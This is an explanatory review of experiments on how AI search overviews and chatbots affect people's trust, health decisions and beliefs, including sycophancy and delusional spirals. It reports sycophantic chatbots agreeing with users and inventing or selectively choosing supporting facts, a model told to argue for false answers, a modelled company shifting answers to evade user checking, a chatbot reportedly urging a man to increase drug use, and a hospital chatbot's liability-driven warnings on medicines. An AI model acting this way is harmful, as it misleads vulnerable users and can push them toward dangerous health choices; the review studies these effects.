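Whatever is at the top of the page can influence careful readers too. Many participants wrote thoughtful explanations, and some questioned the snippet's source. Those who spent longer searching were no less likely to adopt the snippet's type of reason.

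### A wrong AI overview and a chatbot that coaches

In the 2026 experiment by Bink and colleagues, replacing the snippet with the faulty AI overview described earlier cut correct answers from 65.9% to 43.2%.

A third group saw the same overview beside the coaching chatbot, which asked people how they would check a claim and suggested methods such as lateral reading (leaving a page to see what other sources say about it). The chatbot would not answer the medical question itself. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly.

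The researchers write that this group matched the one with ten links, because the difference between them was not significant at the strict threshold they had set for testing four hypotheses (p = 0.043, where they required 0.0125). But this group's 52.2% is closer to the result for the faulty overview alone than to the result for ten links, and each group had only 81 to 92 people, so the coaching may have undone some of the overview's harm or none of it.

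The chatbot's coaching seems to have replaced the checking it recommended, which is one reason it didn't help more. Nearly everyone assigned the chatbot used it, for about three minutes on average, and most went to it before searching. Only 42.4% then opened any result, compared with 64.2% of people with the overview alone and 85.2% of those with ten links. Some participants wanted an answer, and one told the chatbot, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others said it made them think.

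People who had just read a wrong answer were again about as confident as people who had read none. Confidence averaged 5.33 out of 7 with ten links, 5.27 with the faulty overview and 5.08 with the chatbot added, and these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

### How often the prominent answer is wrong

The 2026 experiment measures only how much harm a wrong overview does, not how often overviews are wrong or how much a correct one would have helped.

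The 2022 experiment tested both correct and wrong snippets, so it allows a rough estimate of how accurate a snippet must be to do more good than harm. If a share *p* of snippets is correct, the average reader does as well as with ten ordinary results when

75.0*p* + 32.3(1 − *p*) = 65.6

which gives a *p* of about 0.78. Using the change in each group instead of its final score gives about 0.58, because the groups started at different levels. Snippets would therefore have to be right somewhere between 60% and 80% of the time before people who knew little about a treatment gained from them on average. This treats all mistakes as equal, however, and being wrong about jet lag matters far less than stopping a medicine that keeps someone well.

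Real answers probably meet that threshold on many health questions, but nobody has measured this well. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy. The 33% rate of disagreement between overviews and snippets mentioned earlier isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show which answer is wrong, and two answers that agree may both be wrong.

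In the same audit, Hu and colleagues varied whether a query was positive, neutral or negative in tone while keeping its topic and type of question the same. They found no evidence that the overviews took on the query's tone. This weakens the argument that a single answer favours the asker's belief, at least for short queries on subjects where Google says it takes extra care. The finding doesn't cover long messages to a chat assistant, such as one about a metallic taste and a dismissive doctor.

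### Citations raise trust even when they are useless

Citations are the usual remedy for a wrong answer because they let readers check it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how citations affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on questions such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. They then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the text seemed.

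Adding references with links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave chatbot answers zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the irrelevant sources, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

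People seldom open the links, so a citation often reassures them without informing them. Citations still help the few who follow them, and they let journalists and researchers find mistakes. But a wrong answer with links may well be more dangerous than the same answer without them.

Li and Aral told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful, using randomly drawn numbers. High shares raised trust and low shares reduced it.

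### Marking the doubtful parts

An assistant could also mark the claims it is unsure of, but two experiments seem to differ on whether that works. Li and Aral coloured uncertain passages orange and, in some answers, confident passages green. Both versions reduced trust, though designers would expect green to increase it. Any marking may remind readers that the answer could be wrong.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people chose the car with more cargo space for its length, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, a now very old model. In the first experiment, with 90 people, those using the AI tool finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries, and enjoyed it more. When the tool was right, they chose about as accurately as people using search.

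The last choice included a Toyota whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong, because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. People relied too heavily on the tool for this choice. In a second experiment, some users saw colour-coded highlighting on information that might be incorrect. They spotted substantially more errors and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures stayed the same.

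The two findings are compatible because lower trust helps people when a claim is wrong but hurts them when it is correct. In the study by Spatharioti and colleagues, the marks helped people find a specific error, and they could check the claim with a quick search for one number. A marked sentence about drug toxicity would take much more work to check. Marks also depend on the system detecting its own mistakes, so they can't help when it assigns high confidence to a wrong claim.

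### Warm answers and the habit of checking

Chat assistants often sound friendly, which might make their errors easier to accept. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Half of the answers were correct. Some participants saw answers from a neutral chatbot, and others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could use the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

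The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also nearly doubled the odds that they agreed with a correct one, though that result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). It had no significant effect on overall accuracy or on how often people checked. The researchers conclude that warmth encourages overreliance, but it probably makes people a little more likely to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

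Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person, especially on how much they trusted chatbots in general. People were not detectably more likely to check a wrong answer than a correct one, which seriously undermines the idea that readers will investigate when something looks off.

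People who visited more websites weren't clearly more accurate either, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which the web is misleading. For example, dolphins were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, but many pages say elephants were. A person looking for a page to confirm the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find one.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI tools than usual. People who consult several tools may simply be more accurate anyway, so the study gives little support to the suggestion by Yazan and colleagues that a second AI is a practical way to check answers. The sample also leaves out the many people who quit when asked to install the extension, and those who stayed may check more than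 most.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people lose trust in an assistant that keeps making mistakes, provided someone tells them about the mistakes.

Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In some versions of the study, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

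| Fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four consecutive wrong answers did not detectably reduce the model's influence. In the last row, the model argued against a correct answer that people had been about 95% sure of, and it still changed the minds of nearly half of those it had misled four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

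People could sometimes tell true answers from false ones. In the earlier conversations of the last version, they accepted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. This difference disappeared when the model gave only a recommendation without arguing for it, so the arguments seem to give people something to judge. But rejecting a false answer in one conversation did not make them more cautious in the next.

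A good record can also make the rare mistake more convincing. In the first experiment, a model that had been right four times persuaded people of a false answer 96% of the time, compared with 71% for one that had been right twice. Each figure comes from fewer than 25 people. The results suggest that as assistants improve, they may mislead people less often, but people may be more likely to believe each wrong answer.

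The study was harsher than ordinary use in some ways, because the researchers instructed the model to persuade people of false answers and didn't allow participants to look anything up. But people often get poor feedback on their private beliefs about health. If the person with the medicine stopped taking it, the metallic taste might fade within days while the illness took weeks to return, so the earliest feedback would support the wrong answer.

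### Position, wording or belief in the machine

Three common explanations for why people accept a wrong single answer are that it sits at the top of the page, that it is fluent and well argued, and that people believe a machine has no reason to mislead them. All three applied to the faulty overview in the 2026 Regensburg experiment, so that experiment can't separate their effects. Other experiments are better suited to separating them.

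| Experiment | What stayed the same | What changed | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bink and colleagues, 2023 | Nearly all the results on the page | Which result came first, in a box | Position |
| Yazan and colleagues | Facts and links | Warm or neutral tone | Wording |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | The answer recommended | Conversation or bare hint | Wording |
| Li and Aral | The text | Label: AI or traditional search | Belief in the machine |
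| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | Task and instructions | Language model or human adviser | Wording and belief together |

There is good evidence that a result's position affects people's opinions. In the 2023 experiment, the strongest results for both sides always filled the top four places, and opinions still followed whichever result was in the box. But the box looks different from the other results and highlights an answer, so the experiment didn't test rank alone. Epstein and Robertson's election experiments, which changed only the order of ordinary links, suggest that rank matters by itself.

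Wording matters too, but a wrong answer can mislead people without an AI's fluent prose. The wrong snippets in the 2022 experiment came from ordinary web pages and misled people as much as the faulty overview did later. Arguing for an answer adds to its effect. When Jones and colleagues had the model discuss its answer, 42% of people switched to it, compared with 17% when it gave only a one-line hint. People could also ask questions in the conversation, so fluent prose doesn't explain the whole gap. The effect of tone alone, in the experiment with the warm chatbot, was much less certain.

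The idea that people trust AI answers because they think machines are neutral has the weakest support. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text less when it was labeled as AI-generated than when it was labeled as coming from traditional search. If people generally thought AI was especially neutral, the AI label should have raised trust. But a search engine is also a machine, and people may well think of Google as neutral, so the comparison can't show whether people would trust either more than a named person. Frequent users of AI trusted the AI version more than others did, and many more people have become frequent users since the study.

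People accepted the language model's answer 83% of the time and another participant's 65% of the time. Trust in AI could explain the difference, because 94% of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI, even though the instructions called both advisers "an advisor". But the model's messages were also about four times as long, so it may have persuaded people with better arguments.

In the same experiment, about half of the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. They were persuaded about as often as those who guessed correctly (51% in one group and 47% in the other, a difference well within chance). These beliefs were not randomly assigned, but the results show no sign that people find an adviser more convincing when they think it is a machine.

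What would protect people depends on why they trust a wrong answer. An "AI-generated" label addresses trust in the machine, which seems to matter least. If the answer's position on the page matters more, Google could reduce the harm from a doubtful AI overview by placing it below the links, so that frightened readers don't see it first. This wouldn't help with a chat assistant, which has no list of links to put above its answer and can keep arguing.

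## Whether people act on what a single answer says

People can accept a wrong answer without acting on it. Someone who reads that their medicine is toxic may become more convinced that it is harming them (a changed opinion), say they plan to stop taking it (a stated intention) or actually stop (an act). Researchers can measure opinions and intentions with a few questions on a screen. To observe an act, they need medical records, real money or some other trace of what people did, so there is less evidence at each step.

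### Adding an overview to a page of results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured both opinions and intentions. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The rest also saw an AI overview that summarised only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the overview from the same 12 results, so it added emphasis but no new information.

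Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a policy restricting it. The table shows how far the overviews moved these ratings towards the position they supported, compared with the ratings of people who saw no overview.

| Outcome (six-point scale) | Overview on benefits | Overview on harms | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
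| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 | .052 |
| Intention | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 | .018 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 | .017 |

The effect size is roughly the share of the variation in people's ratings associated with the kind of page they saw. It was about 5% for attitudes and less than 2% for intentions and policy support. A shift of 0.35 points is equivalent to about one person in three moving one step along the scale while everyone else stays put. That is small for any one reader, but it could add up when millions of people read similar overviews.

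Only the overviews about harms clearly changed intentions, but when the researchers compared the two kinds of overview directly, the difference in their effect on intentions was well within what chance could produce. If warnings do affect plans more than reassurance does, that would be worrying for someone who already fears a medicine.

Placement had a significant effect only on attitudes, and that effect was small (.004). By rough arithmetic, an overview about harms moved attitudes by 0.53 points at the top of the page and 0.27 in the middle. Moving a doubtful overview down the page would probably weaken its influence but not remove it. The estimates for intentions were in the same direction, so placement may have a small effect on those too.

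The trial tested the effect of adding an overview to a list of search results, and every participant could see the same balanced results. A chat assistant that gave the same one-sided summary without a list might have a larger effect, but the trial didn't include one. Participants also couldn't click on anything and hadn't chosen the topic.

People stated their intentions just after viewing the page, and the team did not check whether anyone later drank raw milk. Savoia and Roozenbeek (2026) did include a web-search group when they tested a personalised climate chatbot on 1,201 people, but they too asked how willing people were to change their behaviour.

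### Shallower learning and weaker advice

Across seven experiments with 10,462 people, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) found signs that people who learned from a single answer came away less committed to it than people who used web search. We would expect them to be more committed if single answers drove people to act.

In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They researched the topic with either ChatGPT or Google and then wrote the friend advice. According to *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to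 person.

To test whether ChatGPT had simply given people less varied information, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same material, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some read its ordinary results and others read its AI Overview. The summaries led to shallower knowledge in both experiments, according to *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025). Adding links to ChatGPT's replies in an experiment with roughly 800 people didn't solve the problem. Only about one in four of them clicked a link, according to *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* (Science News Explores).

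The researchers also showed the advice to other people, who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic. These readers found the advice from AI users less helpful and were less likely to adopt it. Science News Explores reports that the writers were less likely to adopt their own advice, but according to the paper's abstract and Melumad's own account, it was the readers who were less likely to adopt it. The experiments therefore show that learning from a single answer makes people's advice less persuasive. They don't directly show that it makes people less willing to follow their own advice, although feeling little ownership of the advice might have that effect.

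These results count against the claim that a single answer leads people to act because it is easy to absorb. People seem less invested in what they learn this way, and they pass it on less convincingly. Someone who read one summary about a supposedly poisonous medicine might have more trouble persuading a relative to stop taking it than someone who spent an evening collecting links.

But stopping a medicine, unlike planting a garden, doesn't take knowledge or persistence. Shallow knowledge may even be more dangerous with a medicine, because someone who has read only a summary may not learn that stopping suddenly is risky. The participants were also paid volunteers whose reward didn't depend on how good their advice was.

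### What people say they did

Asking people later whether they followed an answer comes closer to measuring what they did. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

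That figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because 59.5% of people who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed its advice. Some people may say yes to please the researchers, or count things they would have done anyway. The gap of 16 percentage points better indicates what a conversation about a personal problem adds.

People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Giving the model personal details raised the overall rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, which suggests an assistant that stores details about its users may have slightly more influence on what they do.

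The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial mostly measures willingness to follow sensible advice. Nobody checked what participants had actually done. The trial also had no search group, and a list of links might have prompted just as many people to act.

### Choices with money at stake

Two experiments observed people's choices directly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among 11 investment products, with a real bonus that depended on how the investments performed. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI, and could change their choices. The researchers scored each final portfolio from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). The two groups' average scores differed by 0.37,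 so about 37% of the difference in the advice carried over into what people chose.

About 81% of people changed their portfolio, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change. Because the recommendation was a fixed piece of text rather than a conversation, this is good evidence that a single answer can change a choice. Adding a short explanation of the reasoning made no detectable difference.

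In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), about 420 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant and some did not discuss it. Participants rated the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

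When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human ones £35.90. The two groups had little reason to donate differently, so similar donations don't mean that people ignored the AI. In the pension experiment, people were deliberately given different advice, and their choices differed. Behaviour may therefore depend more on what an adviser recommends than on how convincing the adviser seems.

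### A chatbot before a hospital visit

The most relevant study of health decisions is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a month-long field experiment in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked an appointment online, usually about a day ahead, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a medical chatbot. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits to 117 doctors, each of whom saw patients with and without the link.

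Patients mostly described their symptoms and asked what was causing them. They mentioned medicines in only about 11% of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 59% of its replies. It attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of general medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to get into trouble for recommending a harmful drug than an unnecessary test.

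| Outcome | Source | Effect of offering the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed a medicine | Hospital records | Down 4.6 points, from about 87% |
| Doctor ordered a diagnostic test | Hospital records | Up 2.7 points, from about 23% |
| Patient intended to follow the doctor's advice fully | Patient survey | Down from 90% to 84.5% |
| Patient bought the prescribed medicines | Hospital records | No detectable change |
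| Patient completed the prescribed tests | Hospital records | No detectable change |

Only 17.1% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it before their visit. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the effect on those who used it was about six times the average across everyone offered it, or about 27 percentage points fewer prescriptions (4.6 ÷ 0.171) and about 16 points more tests. These estimates apply to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot, who was more likely to be young, male and employed.

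The chatbot therefore influenced real treatment in the direction of its advice. But doctors decide which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The changes occurred mostly with doctors who said they were open to medical knowledge that patients had picked up elsewhere, and were largely absent with those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. Patients seem to have passed the chatbot's caution on to their doctors, who could accept or reject it.

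The patients' behaviour shows that intentions and actions can differ. Patients offered the chatbot were less likely to plan to follow all of their doctor's advice, but they bought their medicines and completed their tests at about the same rates as everyone else. However, only 13% of patients answered the survey about their plans, and those offered the chatbot were somewhat less likely to respond. Most people offered the chatbot never opened it, so a real change in purchases could have gone undetected. The chatbot also changed who received a prescription, so the patients with something to buy may have differed between the groups.

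Receiving fewer prescriptions may not have harmed patients. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, which were among the drugs that patients with the chatbot received less often. Those patients were also slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant and may not reflect better health.

The experiment compared access to the chatbot with no access, so it can't show whether a page of links would have had the same effect. The chatbot's caution about medicines is not unusual. When Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all six were far more likely to recommend tests without caution than medicines.

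### Deciding to stop a medicine

This caution could backfire with people who believe their medicine is poisoning them, because they could read a warning about side effects as a reason to stop taking it. The same warning may be sensible for someone thinking of taking the drug without seeing a doctor. In the hospital, a doctor had to agree before the chatbot's advice changed a prescription, but a person at home can skip a dose without anyone's agreement.

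Stopping a medicine is also easier than most of the acts in these studies. It costs nothing and nobody sees it, so people who intend to stop may be more likely to follow through than people who intend to plant a garden. But a person who intends to stop can still take the evening tablet out of habit. Chen and colleagues recorded whether patients bought their medicines, which doesn't show whether they took them. A frightened patient might well keep collecting tablets without taking them.

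With medicines, following advice partway, as most people did with their pensions, isn't necessarily safer than following it fully. Someone half persuaded by a frightening answer might halve the dose or take the tablets only on bad days, which can also be dangerous with some medicines.

Like a warning in a search preview, an answer could also prevent the act without changing the belief. In the UK trial, 73% of the people who discussed their health with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, so there is a fair chance that a person would follow a reply telling them to call a pharmacist first.

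## Whether agreement over a long conversation strengthens harmful beliefs

A long conversation can make an assistant less likely to advise someone who thinks their medicine is poisoning them to call a pharmacist. The person chooses which symptoms to mention and how to describe them. If they write about "the poisoning" and the assistant repeats the phrase, its next reply is based on text in which both have used it. Each time the assistant agrees, further agreement fits the conversation better. The person may also feel that someone else has looked at the facts and reached the same conclusion.

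### How agreement can raise confidence without evidence

Suppose the person is 60% sure of the poisoning. That is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, gives the new odds after a reply:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

If a person assumes that the assistant is twice as likely to agree when they are right as when they are wrong, each agreeing reply doubles the odds they give to being right.

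| Agreeing replies | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 86% |
| 3 | 12 | 92% |

But if the assistant would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, its replies were not evidence, and the person should still be 60% sure. They calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the assistant's agreement depended on whether the belief was true.

Real assistants are probably somewhere in between. If one agreed with 90% of users who were right and 80% of users who were wrong, each agreeing reply would justify multiplying a user's odds of being right by only 1.125, and three would justify raising the user's confidence from 60% to 68%. The justified increase is smaller if the second reply agrees partly because the first one did, since it is then weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

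### Formal models of a spiral

An assistant can strengthen a harmful belief without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a rational user who states a theory, gets back examples that fit it, and assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the world. Averaged over all the theories the user might have stated, confidence in any one theory is the same after the reply as before it, so users as a group learn nothing. Individual users still become more confident in the theory they stated. Suppose 100 people were each 60% sure that the tablets were toxic, and each had a 60% chance of telling the assistant so and a 40% chance of saying the tablets were safe. About 60 would end up nearly certain that the tablets were toxic and about 40 nearly certain that they were safe, whatever the tablets contained.

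Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". In each of 100 rounds, the user states a view, and the bot looks at two facts and reports one. On average, three facts in five point to the truth. When the bot replies impartially, it picks one of the two facts at random, but when it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the view the user just stated, and makes it up if necessary. The researchers counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

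Each reply multiplies or divides this user's odds by 1.5, so 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones are enough to cause a spiral. By a rough calculation, that happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial bot. Spirals became significantly more common when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and occurred in half of conversations when all were. A bot that made up facts at random misled fewer users than one that made up facts to agree with them, so agreeing added to the harm the falsehoods caused.

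Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, limiting the bot to true facts, reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. Two facts in five point the wrong way, so the chance that at least one of the two facts available to the bot does is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The bot can therefore usually find something true that supports a mistake. This fits the earlier finding by Costello and colleagues that an AI restricted to accurate claims could still promote conspiracy theories.

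The second remedy was to make the user aware that the bot might be sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, and users who met an extremely sycophantic bot soon learned to discount it. Moderately sycophantic bots still misled some of them. With these users, a bot limited to true facts did more damage than one that could lie, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

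These results show that a careful reasoner can fall into a spiral, but not how often people do. The simulated user gets information only from the bot, whereas the person with the medicine could talk to a pharmacist or a sister. A later modelling paper, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), criticises earlier work for leaving out such influences. In the model from *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), sycophantic feedback amplifies a person's initial view once it passes a critical threshold, but strong enough outside evidence can reverse the process.

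Researchers usually blame sycophancy on training, because people give high ratings to replies that agree with them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that it could arise even if agreement earned no reward. In their model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe, because users are less likely to catch those errors.

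### How people respond to an agreeable assistant

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and they revised their guess and their confidence after each.

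| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Telling it to be enthusiastic and validating didn't make the results worse, since 11.8% of people in that group found the rule. Confidence rose by only 5 points after two new sequences, compared with 26 points after two replies in the doubling example. The default chatbot mostly spared people the doubt that random numbers would have caused. However, a number puzzle is very different from a fear about one's health, and more people in the random group quit before giving a final rating.

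In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

The team then ran three experiments on conflicts with other people. Participants got either a sycophantic reply or one that didn't simply take their side. They then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares the sycophantic group with the other group.

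| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, eight-turn live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the warmth of the wording nor the label made a significant difference. The effect was smallest in the only experiment with a real conversation, which does not fit well with the idea that back-and-forth makes agreement more powerful, though this may be because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the researchers also report that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often. Participants may have become more certain partly because the replies left out the other person's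 side.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots across three experiments. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. They also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic chatbot.

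### Flattery or missing facts

The agreeing assistant that Sharma and colleagues tested both flattered users and left out evidence. Later work by Rathje and colleagues suggests that leaving out evidence matters more. They found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the chat.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the effects of slanted information and flattery separately. Participants read AI search replies about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The replies favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. For the person with the medicine, a cold reply that listed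 only toxic effects might therefore do more damage than a warm one that also explained why the dose was safe.

An assistant can strengthen a belief without sounding certain. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale, read a short AI reply to each, and rate them again. Ratings moved towards the AI's position by 15.6 points after plainly worded replies, 13.2 after emphatic ones and 10.6 after hesitant ones. Replies with more facts, statistics and sources moved ratings further.

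The AI agreed with people in roughly 57% of responses, and about half of those replies (28.7% of all responses) made the person more confident. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because the AI was always right about the factual claims. People who started with strong beliefs moved less, so these figures may overstate how much a single reply would affect a firm conviction.

### Evidence that people discount agreement

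*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the worry that a chatbot's agreement strengthens harmful beliefs. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then chose either without help or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. If such advice pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, those leaning opposite ways should have ended up further apart.

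People who used a chatbot ended up closer together than people who didn't, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices normally vary). Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but still didn't leave them further apart than people without one. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a sycophantic prompt had no detectable added effect.

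Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to agree with them, so they correct for it when judging a reply. In the doubling example, such a person would barely raise their odds after an agreeing reply but would take an objection seriously. People who rarely used AI moved less towards the other side, which fits this explanation because they have had less practice at correcting for agreement.

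Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a non-sycophantic one and had no group without AI. The difference between the groups could therefore come partly from the non-sycophantic AI making people less sure of themselves. They also note that in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on attitudes, though models given stronger instructions to agree or disagree sometimes did.

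Ordinary sycophancy in a short chat probably doesn't harden most people's views. Batista and Griffiths found harm from a default model, but their participants were solving a puzzle and depended on the chatbot for every new piece of evidence. In the decision experiment, even a slanted reply often contained a useful fact or argument that the person had missed. A frightened patient who has stopped listening to their doctor may be more like the puzzle-solvers. Nobody has run this kind of experiment on people with delusions or serious fears about their health.

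None of these experiments varied the length of the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with one study in which Americans talked to a sycophantic AI over three weeks. By the end, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. The researchers didn't measure false beliefs, but a person who turns away from friends also loses the outside evidence that could break a spiral.

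### Delusional spirals

Journalists and researchers use "delusional spiral" for a long series of chats in which someone becomes convinced of something wildly implausible. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, according to Chandra and colleagues, who draw on reporting by the *New York Times*. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, increased his drug use. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men suspected at some point that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on, much as some of the warned users did in the simulations.

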